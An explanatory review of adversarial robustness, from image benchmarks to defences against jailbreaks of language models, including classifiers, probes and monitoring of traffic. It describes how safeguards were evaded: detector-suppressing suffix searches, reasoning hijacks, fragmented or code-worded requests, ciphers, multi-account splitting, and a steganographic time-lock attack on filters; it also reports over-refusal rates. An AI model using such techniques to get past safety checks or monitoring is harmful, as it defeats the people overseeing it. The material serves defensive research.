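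A network looks safer than it is if the attack used to test it searches poorly. Mądry and colleagues checked their attack for this weakness by restarting it from 100,000 random points around each of five images. The losses it reached were all similar, so they conjectured that other gradient attacks would not do much better. Their network for CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes, classified 46 per cent of attacked images correctly. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that runs the same four attacks on every model, later measured 44.04 per cent. Other defences did much worse on the leaderboard, including one from a leading conference in 2020 that scored 0.26 per cent.

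### Robust and ordinary accuracy

The best model on RobustBench in April 2026 was one that Bartoldson and colleagues had published two years earlier. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed it first in June.

| CIFAR-10 model | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under attack, up to 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94.78% | 0% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% |

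Comparing the best robust model with the undefended one understates how much ordinary accuracy is lost to robustness. The gap is only about one percentage point, but the robust model is a much larger network and was trained on 300 million extra synthetic images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models with ordinary ones. The best ordinary classifier for CIFAR-10 is 99.5 per cent accurate, almost six points ahead of the best robust model. Against ordinary networks of the same or a similar design, the average loss was 7.6 points on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. About half of these comparisons had to use a similar design because the same one wasn't available.

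Bunzel reports a highest robust accuracy of 75.28 per cent, for a modified version of the Bartoldson model. RobustBench also lists 75.28 per cent for the modified model under the standard attacks, but ranks it second using a lower score of 73.10 per cent, because attacks that work around the modification succeeded more often.

Bartoldson and colleagues also estimated how far larger networks and more data could raise robust accuracy. They trained networks of 6 to 316 million weights on up to 100 million images and fitted the formula

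*loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E*

*N* is the number of weights and *D* the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as these grow, but *E* remains. The fitted curve levels off near 90 per cent robust accuracy, and reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times what the study's best model needed. In a small test with people, about a tenth of the attacked images no longer looked like their original class. Part of the remaining gap is therefore a fault in the benchmark, because changes within its limit of 8/255 can alter what such a small picture shows.

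### No agreed limit for text

The limit on pixel changes is a proxy for requiring that the picture still show the same thing. Without the limit, an attacker could replace a photo of a cat with one of a dog and count the classifier's new answer as a successful attack. Rando, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Position* (2025) that jailbreaks have no such natural limit, because developers want to prevent harmful replies whatever the prompt. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) points out that attackers also don't usually need to hide their changes from people.

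A set of attacks that included every possible prompt would be too broad, because an attacker could paste in harmful text and ask the model to repeat it, which would produce a harmful reply but give the attacker nothing new. A narrower set, such as all suffixes of up to 20 tokens, is precise but leaves out attacks that use verse, translation or role play. Even with an agreed set, developers would need a measure of harm to replace the loss, and the judge models that researchers use for this make mistakes.

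Rando and colleagues conclude that there is little hope of defences with principled foundations for language models. Developers can still train a model against a set of attacks they know how to search, but a model that resists those attacks may not resist others.

### Training on prompts and on activations

Adversarial training for a language model typically minimises a loss with three parts:

*log p(harmful reply | attacked request) − log p(refusal | attacked request) − log p(good reply | ordinary request)*

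The first two terms make the model less likely to comply with an attack and more likely to refuse. The third is meant to keep the model useful.

The most direct approach, R2D2, runs the gradient search GCG during training to find suffixes that defeat the current model. This takes over 100 hours of processor time for a model with 7 billion parameters. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, 2024) proposed CAT, which needs much less computation. CAT alters the list of numbers that represents each token, so the attack can follow gradients as it would with an image. Most of the altered lists match no real token, but Xhonneux reported that the training also protected five models against attacks made of ordinary text. Latent adversarial training (LAT) applies the same idea to the activity in the model's later layers.

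*MixAT* (2025) tested whether this protection holds against a wider range of attacks. It also introduced a method that rewrites each harmful request persuasively and then alters the numbers that represent the rewritten text. The test used 40 harmful requests. A model counted as broken on a request if it complied when asked directly or under any of six kinds of attack. The results below are for Zephyr 7B, an open chat model with little safety training. The harmless questions come from *XSTest*, and KL and SFT are two variants of LAT.

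| Training attacks | GCG success | At least one attack worked | Harmless questions answered | Estimated training cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 100% | 98.8% | none |
| GCG suffixes (R2D2) | 0% | 77.5% | 33.6% | $192 |
| Altered token numbers (CAT) | 12.5% | 67.5% | 50.0% | $20 |
| Altered activity (LAT KL) | 45.0% | 97.5% | 93.2% | $8 |
| Altered activity (LAT SFT) | 20.0% | 52.5% | 38.4% | $8 |
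| Persuasive rewrites only | 55.0% | 77.5% | 94.0% | $9 |
| MixAT | 12.5% | 15.0% | 74.0% | $11 |
| MixAT with some GCG suffixes | 2.5% | 7.5% | 56.4% | $80 |

Training on one kind of attack protected mainly against that kind. R2D2 stopped every GCG suffix, but persuasive rewrites still worked on 65 per cent of requests. Training on two kinds of attack together, as MixAT does, protected far better than training on either alone. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to LAT, because the Llama 3 model released by LAT's developers was broken on 40 per cent of requests, compared with 67.5 per cent for the version the MixAT team trained with the same public code. One of the six test attacks was also a kind of persuasive rewrite that MixAT had trained on.

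MixAT caused much more over-refusal in stronger models. The share of harmless questions answered fell from 98 to 40 per cent on Llama 3 8B and from 99 to 47 per cent on Qwen2.5 32B. Scores on a multiple-choice knowledge test hardly changed, but Llama 3's score for open-ended conversation fell from 73.3 to 55.6, so a developer who checked only the knowledge test would have missed most of the damage. Also training on harmless requests that share the wording of harmful ones, as DeShortcut-Align does, might reduce over-refusal.

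As in the original formula, the attacks have to keep up with the model. When the MixAT team generated all the training attacks in advance against the original model, the share of requests on which at least one attack worked rose from 12.5 to 25 per cent on Zephyr and from 25 to 52.5 per cent on Llama 3. (The paper's main table gives 15 per cent for the normal version on Zephyr, a difference of one request.)

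Ordinary adversarial training averages the loss over all attacks, so a few very successful ones may have little influence. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) introduces WARDEN, which instead weights each attack in proportion to *exp(loss/τ)*. If *τ* is 1, an attack with a loss of 3 counts about 7.4 times as much as one with a loss of 1. Adding WARDEN to one existing method lowered the average success rate of four kinds of attack on Mistral 7B from 44.1 to 20.6 per cent.

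On Llama 3 8B, one version of WARDEN reduced the attack success rate to zero, but the model then handled only 65 per cent of 40 simple harmless questions properly. The test also used only 40 harmful requests, so the zero is not conclusive. An attack that works on 7 per cent of such requests would still fail on all 40 about one time in twenty.

### Circuit breakers

Adversarial training teaches a model how to reply to particular attacks. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) introduced circuit breakers, which are instead meant to disrupt the internal activity that would produce a harmful reply. Attackers can phrase a request in many ways, but the model may represent the harmful content similarly each time.

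Training starts with two copies of the same model. One stays fixed, and the other learns from harmful and harmless texts. If *h₀* is the fixed copy's activity and *h* that of the learning copy, the loss is roughly

*a · max(0, cos(h, h₀)) on harmful texts + b · ‖h − h₀‖ on harmless texts*

The cosine is 1 when the two activities point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The first term therefore pushes the model's activity on harmful content away from its old direction, until the model can no longer continue that content coherently. The second term keeps its activity on harmless content as it was. Zou, Phan and colleagues reported that this method cut average attack success on two open models by almost 90 per cent, with very little loss of performance on general tests.

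Later attacks were much more successful. Derya and Sunar report in *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) that Schwinn and Geisler broke both released models on every request by making three changes to one of the attacks in the original evaluation. Their attack altered the numbers that represent the tokens, which required access to the model's weights, so it doesn't show that a typed prompt would work as well. But Li and colleagues reported in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024) that people could also defeat defences of this kind in ordinary multi-turn conversations. Circuit breakers are also among the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked in 2025.

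### JBShield and its re-examination

Other defences screen the model's internal activity without changing its weights. JBShield uses sample prompts to compute two directions in this activity, one that separates harmful requests from harmless ones and another that separates jailbreaks from the plain harmful requests behind them. It flags a prompt only if the resulting activity matches both directions strongly enough. A second component then adjusts the activity to make the model more likely to refuse. JBShield's developers reported that no attack succeeded against Llama 3 8B in some settings, even with suffixes optimised against the defence, but they did not describe that attack in detail.

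JBShield flags a prompt only if it detects both signals, so an attacker can evade it by suppressing either one. Derya and Sunar tested this on Llama 3 8B with 100 harmful requests, using versions of GCG that searched for suffixes with different aims. They counted an attack as successful if JBShield did not flag the prompt and a judge model rated the reply unsafe. The counts in the last column are calculated from the reported percentages.

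| Aim of the suffix search | Requests for which it found a suffix | Suffixes that triggered the harm signal | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaken refusal | 98 | 92.8% | 6 |
| Suppress the jailbreak signal | 100 | 100% | 0 |
| Suppress the harm signal | 94 | 0% | 47 |
| Weaken refusal and suppress the harm signal | 88 | 0% | 47 |

Suppressing the harm signal alone succeeded on 47 of 100 requests, and adding the aim of weakening refusal did not increase that number. Derya and Sunar conclude that a strong attack needs both aims, but they compare success rates among only the suffixes each search found, which were 53.4 per cent for the combined search and 50 per cent for suppressing the harm signal alone. The combined attack still succeeded on 27 requests with JBShield's second component switched on. Recalibrating JBShield with 10 to 50 sample prompts of each kind did not stop the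 attack either.

They then proposed a replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV), which measures how closely the model's activity aligns with the refusal direction at three layers for each of the last five tokens. These 15 numbers form a profile, and RTV flags any prompt whose profile is far from those of both ordinary harmless and harmful requests. At a threshold that flags about 5 per cent of legitimate prompts, it caught all 164 suffix attacks designed to beat JBShield. It caught only 58 per cent of attacks from PAIR, which uses a language model to write fluent jailbreaks, while JBShield caught 77 per cent.

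Derya and Sunar also attacked RTV with full knowledge of how it works and succeeded on 7 per cent of requests. They attribute this result to a conflict between weakening refusal and imitating a harmless profile, but their published formulas don't support that explanation. The search minimises a sum that includes *λ/d²*, where *d* is the distance from the harmless profiles. This term shrinks as *d* grows, so it pushes prompts away from the profiles they are supposed to imitate. In a pilot test of five values of *λ*, the smallest worked best, as one would expect if the term hindered the attack. The code may differ from the formula, but as published, the result is weak evidence that RTV can withstand an attacker who knows about it.

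There are other reasons for caution. Derya and Sunar tested only one model. They also cite attacks by Bailey and colleagues that made a model's activity look harmless to several detectors while the model wrote harmful replies. One of those detectors used the same distance measure as RTV, but applied it to the raw activity.

### Reasoning about safety rules

Ordinary safety training shows a model examples of what to refuse and leaves it to infer the rules. In *Deliberative Alignment* (2024), Guan and colleagues at OpenAI described a way to teach the written rules directly to models that reason before they answer. They first gave a model the relevant rules with each request and had it reason about them in its reply. A judge model selected the best results. They then removed the rules from the prompts and trained the model on the requests, reasoning and answers, so that it would learn to recall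 the rules unaided. Finally, they used reinforcement learning with a judge that could see the rules.

Training a model on rules could help with both shortcuts and corner cases, because a rule about weapons applies equally to a request in prose, verse or Zulu. Guan and colleagues reported that OpenAI's o1 resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o and also refused fewer harmless requests. But the two models also differ in other ways, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the improvement came from the rules.

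*Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) provides the best evidence that longer reasoning helps. Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI varied how long o1-preview and o1-mini reasoned. Attacks generally succeeded less often as the models reasoned for longer, in many cases almost never, although the researchers had not trained the models against those attacks. The benefit was clearest when the task had a definite right answer, such as a sum that the attacker tried to make the model get wrong. It was less reliable for harmful requests, where an attacker could look for a wording that the rules seemed to permit. The past-tense attacks on o1 suggest that longer reasoning doesn't settle what an ambiguous rule means.

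Attackers can also target a model's reasoning. Kuo and colleagues reported in *H-CoT* (2025) that o1's refusal rate on a set of dangerous requests presented as educational fell from 98 per cent to under 2 per cent when the prompt included text imitating the model's reasoning. In *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025), Zhao and colleagues placed long harmless puzzles before harmful requests. The attack succeeded at least 94 per cent of the time on each of four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet. They found that the refusal signal inside open models weakened as the harmless reasoning grew longer and attention moved away from the harmful request. This resembles one explanation of why optimised suffixes work, that the added text draws attention away from the request, but here the model writes much of the distracting text.

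These results are compatible if reasoning protects a model only when the model reasons about the request and the rules. An attacker who controls what the model reasons about can make longer reasoning a weakness. The models in these studies date from 2024 and 2025, so the success rates may not apply to current ones.

Reasoning doesn't prevent over-refusal by itself either, since the models that Liu and colleagues found refusing so many harmless requests were reasoning models.

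### Why robustness may need more data

Schmidt and colleagues proved in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) that learning a robust rule can take far more examples than learning an accurate one. They assumed two classes of points, scattered around opposite centres in *d* dimensions according to a bell curve. With a suitable amount of scatter, a single example is enough to learn a rule that is almost always right on ordinary points. If an attacker may change every coordinate by up to *ε*, any learning method needs a number of examples that grows at least as fast as

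*ε²·√d / log d*

An estimate of the centre from one example is slightly wrong in every coordinate. These errors mostly cancel out on ordinary points, but an attacker can exploit all of them at once, much as small pixel changes add up in a linear classifier. A 224 by 224 pixel photo has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 photo, so if we ignore the logarithm, the formula suggests that about seven times as many examples are needed.

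Schmidt and colleagues also studied data in which every coordinate is either +1 or −1. With a simple rounding step, one example was enough for robustness too, so whether robustness needs more data depends on the kind of data and model. For bell-curve data, Carmon and colleagues showed in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that the additional examples need no labels. This fits later practice with images, where the best robust models all use large amounts of extra data, most of it synthetic.

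Neither assumption holds for language. Prompts don't scatter around two centres, and an attacker replaces whole tokens or rewrites the request, so developers can't use the theorem to work out how many harmful examples to collect. They can't get a simple answer from the training experiments with past-tense and unfinished requests either.

### Accuracy against robustness

More data can't always make a model both accurate and robust. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras et al., 2018) shows this with an artificial task that has two classes, +1 and −1. One strong feature equals the right label with probability *p*, and small changes can't reverse it. Many weak features each lean only slightly towards the right label, but the sign of their average is almost always correct. An attacker who can shift each weak feature by twice its lean can make them all lean the other way.

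Any classifier that is wrong on at most a share *δ* of ordinary inputs then has a robust accuracy of at most

*δ · p / (1 − p)*

If *p* is 0.95, a classifier that is 99 per cent accurate on ordinary inputs can get at most 19 per cent right under attack. A classifier that uses only the strong feature gets 95 per cent right with or without an attack. The developer therefore has to give up four points of ordinary accuracy to gain at least 76 points under attack, and more training data does not remove this trade-off.

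The bound depends on the strong feature being imperfect. If *p* is 0.999, the formula gives a value above 100 per cent and rules nothing out. For language models, the closest equivalent of the strong feature is what a request means, and the weak features are cues such as words, tone and format. When the meaning makes the harm obvious, the theorem allows a model to be both accurate and robust. But for some requests, a researcher and a criminal could use exactly the same words. Accuracy and robustness probably do conflict for these requests, because the model has to guess from weaker evidence, such as a claimed profession, which attackers can fake.

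Most over-refusal in experiments comes from poorly learned rules rather than unclear requests. For example, a model may refuse to explain how to kill a computer process, even though the meaning is clear. Better training could in principle fix this.

### Certified defences

Robust accuracy measured with attacks is only an upper limit, because a better attack might lower it. A certified defence provides a lower limit by proving that no allowed change can alter the answer on a given input. One such model for CIFAR-10, listed on RobustBench, has an accuracy of 32.64 per cent under the standard attacks and provably at least 32.24 per cent under any allowed change. But it classifies only 44.73 per cent of ordinary images correctly.

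Randomised smoothing can provide certificates for much larger networks. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter analysed it in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). The method adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each one and returns the most common answer. A small change to the original image barely changes the whole collection of noisy copies, so it can't overturn a clear majority. If the noise has standard deviation *σ* and the winning class gets at least a share *p* of the votes, the answer stays the same for every change of total length less than

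*R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)*

The function *Φ⁻¹* converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. With *σ* at 0.5 and *p* at 0.9, *R* is about 0.64. The proof holds for any network, but *p* has to be estimated from a sample of noisy copies, so the certificate has a small chance of being wrong.

On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49 per cent of images at a radius of 0.5. The radius limits the length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the values. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a photo, a change of this length moves each by only about a third of 1/255. The guarantee covers every possible attack within the radius, but the changes it covers are very small.

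The method doesn't suit text well, because bell-curve noise can't be added to a word and replacing words at random may change what the request means. SmoothLLM, a defence that Robey and colleagues proposed in 2023, randomly changes characters in several copies of a prompt and follows the majority of the replies. Its guarantee assumes that changing a few characters breaks the attack. This is plausible for a finely tuned suffix but not for a persuasive paragraph that remains readable with a few typos.

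Erase-and-check, which Derya and Sunar mention as a certified defence, suits text better. In its simplest form, it removes tokens one at a time from the end of a prompt, and a safety filter checks the full prompt and every shortened version. If an attacker adds a suffix of up to 20 tokens, one of 21 versions is the original harmful request. If the filter recognises that request, no suffix of up to 20 tokens can hide it. But if the added tokens could be anywhere in a 40-token prompt, the filter would have to check about 600 billion versions to cover every way of removing up to 20 tokens.

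The extra checks also increase over-refusal, because any one of them can wrongly flag a harmless prompt. If each had an independent 0.5 per cent chance of doing so, 21 checks would flag about 10 per cent of harmless prompts. And the guarantee covers only added tokens. If an attacker rewrites the request in the past tense or as verse, removing tokens won't recover the original wording.

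## Safety classifiers around the model

Erase-and-check needs a safety classifier that recognises harmful requests. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic trained two safety classifiers to guard its models, one to check the user's request and the other to check the model's reply.

Training starts from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about permitted and restricted content. For chemical weapons, the rules permit explaining high-school chemistry and restrict purifying certain chemicals. A language model without safety training writes requests under each rule, along with harmful and harmless replies. Other programs translate and paraphrase these examples or rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks. The researchers add harmless requests from contractors to limit over-refusal, then train two language models on the collection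 to act as classifiers.

Developers can update this system quickly by changing a rule and generating new examples. But the classifiers classify requests using what they learned from the examples, not by looking up the rules, so they too can fail on unusual inputs or rely on shortcuts. Translations and rewrites extend the training data only to the kinds of input that the researchers or their programs came up with.

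The output classifier has to work while the model is still writing. At each token, it estimates how likely the complete reply is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the reply, but it can't take back text the user has already read.

### Red-teaming the first system

Sharma and colleagues mainly wanted to stop universal jailbreaks, which they define as strategies that reliably extract detailed harmful information for the vast majority of questions in a domain. Making a chemical weapon takes many steps, and a novice can't tell which answers are wrong. If a jailbreak had an independent 60 per cent chance of giving a good answer for each of ten steps, all ten answers would be good only 0.6 per cent of the time.

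In the first test, 183 active participants tried for two months to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail of one from a model without safeguards. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours (uncertainty range 3,242 to 7,417) and submitted 113 reports, none of which succeeded on all ten questions. However, the classifiers refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, far too much for a public product.

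The most successful participants mostly exploited the scoring. Some reworded a question until it hardly seemed harmful, and others got very long replies that happened to match more items on the grading rubric. One apparent universal jailbreak came from a programming error that let through up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged a reply.

Anthropic then ran a public demonstration for a week in February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people took part, spending about 3,700 hours in over 300,000 chats. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants later did. Anthropic judged one of their strategies a universal jailbreak and another borderline. Successful strategies included ciphers, role play and replacing the names of chemicals with harmless words.

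Breaking the classifiers in the demonstration was in some ways easier than carrying out a real attack. Participants learned from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, which a novice would otherwise have to find out in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas it could fix weaknesses in a real product. But a single universal jailbreak can do a lot of damage if the person who finds it shares it.

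The programmer and blogger Simon Willison was disappointed that Anthropic had set a single universal jailbreak as the goal of the first test, because a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would also reveal worrying gaps. Nine reports in that test got answers to more than six of the ten questions at the half-detail standard. Based on the ten-step calculation, partial success may be much less useful to a novice, but that calculation assumes the attacker can't get the missing steps elsewhere.

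Sharma and colleagues also built a more practical version, which cut the success rate of jailbreak prompts from 86 to 4.4 per cent in the test mentioned earlier. It needed 23.7 per cent more computing power and refused an extra 0.38 per cent of ordinary conversations, about 19 of the 5,000 tested, which was too few to be statistically significant. The increase in refusals was more noticeable for questions about chemistry.

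### Reading both sides of the conversation

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses that later red-teaming found. Attackers could scatter a harmful request in harmless-looking pieces through a longer text and have the model reassemble it. They could also get the model to reply in code words, so that chemical instructions seemed to be about food flavourings. The output classifier could not interpret such a reply because it did not have the request that explained the code.

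These attacks also made the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2 per cent on a set of difficult science questions, but it scored 32.3 and 49 per cent under two of these attacks. The gap between those two scores suggests that attackers could find other attacks that reduce the model's performance less.

Anthropic's remedy was an exchange classifier, which evaluates the reply together with the request. It used 50 per cent more computing power than the earlier pair of classifiers, so Cunningham and colleagues put a less demanding classifier in front of it. This first classifier checks all traffic and passes anything suspicious to the exchange classifier. A false alarm at the first stage uses some extra computing power but doesn't cause a refusal, so the first stage can be very sensitive.

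The final version's first stage is a probe, which gives each token a score *z*. The probe is a linear classifier, like the simple spam filter described earlier, but its features are the numbers that describe the main model's activity across all its layers. The model has already computed these numbers to write its reply, so the probe adds almost no computation. The researchers estimate that a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion.

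Training such a probe is difficult because the labels apply to whole conversations. Suppose two replies begin with the same harmless paragraph, and only one goes on to give harmful instructions. Ordinary training would push the probe to give that paragraph a 50 per cent chance of being harmful. Cunningham and colleagues instead average the scores over 16 tokens and weight the error at each position in proportion to *exp(z/τ)*, where *z* is now the averaged score. With *τ* at 1, a position that scores 3 counts about 400 times as much as one that scores −3. The probe therefore incurs little penalty for scoring the opening paragraph as harmless, but a large penalty for a confident false alarm in a harmless reply.

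When the probe's score is high enough, a separate classifier also reads the exchange, and the system combines the two scores with weights of 0.55 and 0.45. The combination worked better than either part alone, probably because the two made different mistakes.

The table compares four systems. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that obtained answers to more than five of eight questions, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

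| System | Running cost, first system = 100 | Red-teaming attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, without a probe | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Probe and separate classifier | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

The new design is much cheaper to run, and Anthropic estimates that it adds about 1 per cent to the cost of running Claude Opus 4. The improvement in refusals is smaller than the company suggests. It reports an 87 per cent fall, from 0.38 to 0.05 per cent, but the older design's refusal rate was only 0.073 per cent in the direct comparison, so the fall was about a third. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did, so scientists may face more refusals than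 the low average suggests.

The evidence that the newer systems are more robust is reasonable but rests on few cases. At the first system's rate, testers would have found about four high-risk vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, so finding only one could be partly luck. Across the three newer systems, testers found 8 in 993,000 attempts, compared with about 19 expected at the first system's rate. However, the systems guarded different models, and the questions and rewards changed between tests.

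No participant found a universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours. Participants also found none for the two-stage system without a probe, but experts working outside the bounty programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty programme can therefore miss universal jailbreaks that exist.

### Rare attacks and safety margins

Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. If 100 of a million requests are harmful, a classifier that detects 95 per cent of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of harmless ones will flag about 95 harmful requests and 1,000 harmless ones.

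| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful requests | 95 | 5 |
| 999,900 harmless requests | about 1,000 | about 998,900 |

The classifier labels 99.9 per cent of all requests correctly, but only about 9 per cent of the requests it flags are harmful. A company that banned every user with a flagged request would mostly ban innocent people.

Developers set the threshold score at which the classifier blocks a request. If a lower threshold raised detection to 99 per cent and false alarms to 1 per cent, the classifier would stop four more harmful requests and refuse about 9,000 more harmless ones. Those extra refusals would not be justified to block mild insults, but they might be if one of the four harmful requests could help someone cause an epidemic.

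Developers create a safety margin by deliberately setting the threshold low enough to block many requests that are probably harmless, which also makes jailbreaks harder. Suppose clearly harmful requests score 8. With a threshold of 6, an attacker has to disguise such a request well enough to lower its score by just over 2 points, but with a threshold of 3, the score has to drop by more than 5. At the lower threshold, a weak disguise might still get a borderline request through, but not a clearly dangerous one.

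A two-stage system can use a cautious first classifier without refusing every request it flags. During a month of trials on real traffic, Anthropic's probe passed about 55,000 requests in every million (5.5 per cent) to the second stage. The combined system would have refused only about 500 of those.

### Patterns across many requests

In February 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported an automated attack that succeeded against two deployed classifiers, Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5. The institute recommends that developers look for suspicious patterns across traffic, because defences that judge each exchange alone have difficulty stopping such an attack.

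An automated search sends many queries, and the classifier flags many of them before one gets through. Since most flags are false alarms, a series of flags from one account is much stronger evidence of an attack than a single flag. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, an innocent user who sends 1,000 requests will trigger one flag on average. If false alarms were independent, the chance of that user triggering ten or more would be about one in nine million. They aren't fully independent, since a chemist may trigger the same false alarm every day. A person should therefore look at the requests before the company closes an account.

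Monitoring can also catch attackers who divide a harmful project into steps that each look innocent. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) cites a spying campaign in which attackers split computer intrusions into many plausible requests to Anthropic's model. Anthropic disrupted the campaign partly by identifying and banning the accounts involved.

Attackers can respond by using more accounts. If they spread 1,000 flagged requests evenly over 500 accounts, each account has only two flags and looks fairly ordinary. The company then has to work out that the accounts are linked, perhaps from similar wording or shared payment details. Opening many accounts takes time and money, and may itself look suspicious.

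*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is mainly about attackers who copy a model by training another on its replies. It says that existing defences of this kind probably detect attacks only after they happen. Late detection is still useful for closing accounts and retraining classifiers, but it doesn't stop an attacker who needed only one answer.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

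Cybersecurity is especially difficult for classifiers because attackers and defenders do much of the same work. Anthropic faced this problem when it released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It gave a few trusted partners the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, under the name Mythos 5.

In describing Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests into four categories. The classifiers are meant to block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and high-risk work that also has legitimate uses, such as developing exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw). They are meant to allow clearly benign work, such as debugging. Low-risk work falls between the blocked and allowed categories and includes searching for flaws that other tools can already find. Anthropic would like to allow much of this work but blocks a large share of it as a safety margin, which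 is wider than for any earlier model.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon bypassed these safeguards and got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June, after the US government learned of their report, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals, including those in the United States, access to either model (Kahn, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, 2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

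Anthropic maintained that the bypass was minor. The company said in its first statement, quoted in The Indian Express' *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic’s Mythos and Fable*, that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It later reported that several less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. In its view, the Amazon technique entered the safety margin but did not reach the dangerous abilities behind it.

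Fortune (2026) reports that government officials heard the argument about other models and still maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities. The two sides may have used different standards. Anthropic measured what an attacker would gain over other available tools, and by that standard an ability that many models share adds little risk. An official could consider the same ability dangerous in all of them, or could worry about what else the bypass might unlock. Anthropic's tests addressed the first concern better than the second.

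There was also outside evidence of weaknesses in the safeguards. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes Xander Davies, who leads red-teaming at UK AISI, as saying his team had made "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5. Within a few hours, the team had obtained malicious answers to single questions, and after two more days it could sometimes get the model to carry out several malicious steps with software tools. It was unclear whether this influenced the order. Anthropic wrote at the end of June that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, which is consistent with Davies's statement but sounds more reassuring.

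During the suspension, Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic also says researchers at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre examined the old and new safeguards and agreed they were extremely strong.

The 99 per cent figure applies to one known technique. KataGo's developers also trained their Go program against a known attack, and researchers then found others. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine programming. When it blocks a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Users had already complained that the first version was too restrictive, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*.

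### A proof that some filters must fail

Better training can repair particular gaps in a classifier, but Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that no efficient prompt filter can protect every possible language model. The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a calculation that takes a long time for everyone except the person who set it. One such puzzle is to find

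*r^(2^t) mod n*

Here *n* is the product of two secret prime numbers, and "mod *n*" means the remainder after division by *n*. Anyone who doesn't know the primes has to start with *r* and square it *t* times in a row, and extra computers don't help because each step needs the result of the previous one. The person who chose the primes can use them to shorten the exponent first. If *t* is a billion and *n* has 2,048 binary digits, that person needs only a few thousand multiplications, while everyone else needs a billion.

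In the proof, an attacker encrypts a harmful request, using the puzzle's solution as the key. The encrypted request looks like random digits, which language models normally use to choose among likely next words. The attacker feeds these digits to a small language model that writes innocent prompts, and it produces an ordinary-looking prompt with the request hidden in its choice of words. The target model recovers the digits from the words, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and follows it. A filter that runs much faster than the target can't solve the puzzle in the time it has, so it can't distinguish this prompt from an innocent one.

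The result assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which cryptographers have good reason to believe but have not proved. It also assumes that the filter is much faster than the model and has no access to the model's internal activity. Finally, the filter must let most innocent prompts through, because one that blocked every prompt would stop every attack.

The target model must also unpack and obey such prompts. Ball and colleagues admit that this model is contrived, and the theorem shows only that such models can exist, not that any current chatbot is one. Two other theorems cover slower and more powerful filters, but they require the model to cooperate with the attacker through a secret or public key. The cipher attacks described earlier are a real but much weaker parallel.

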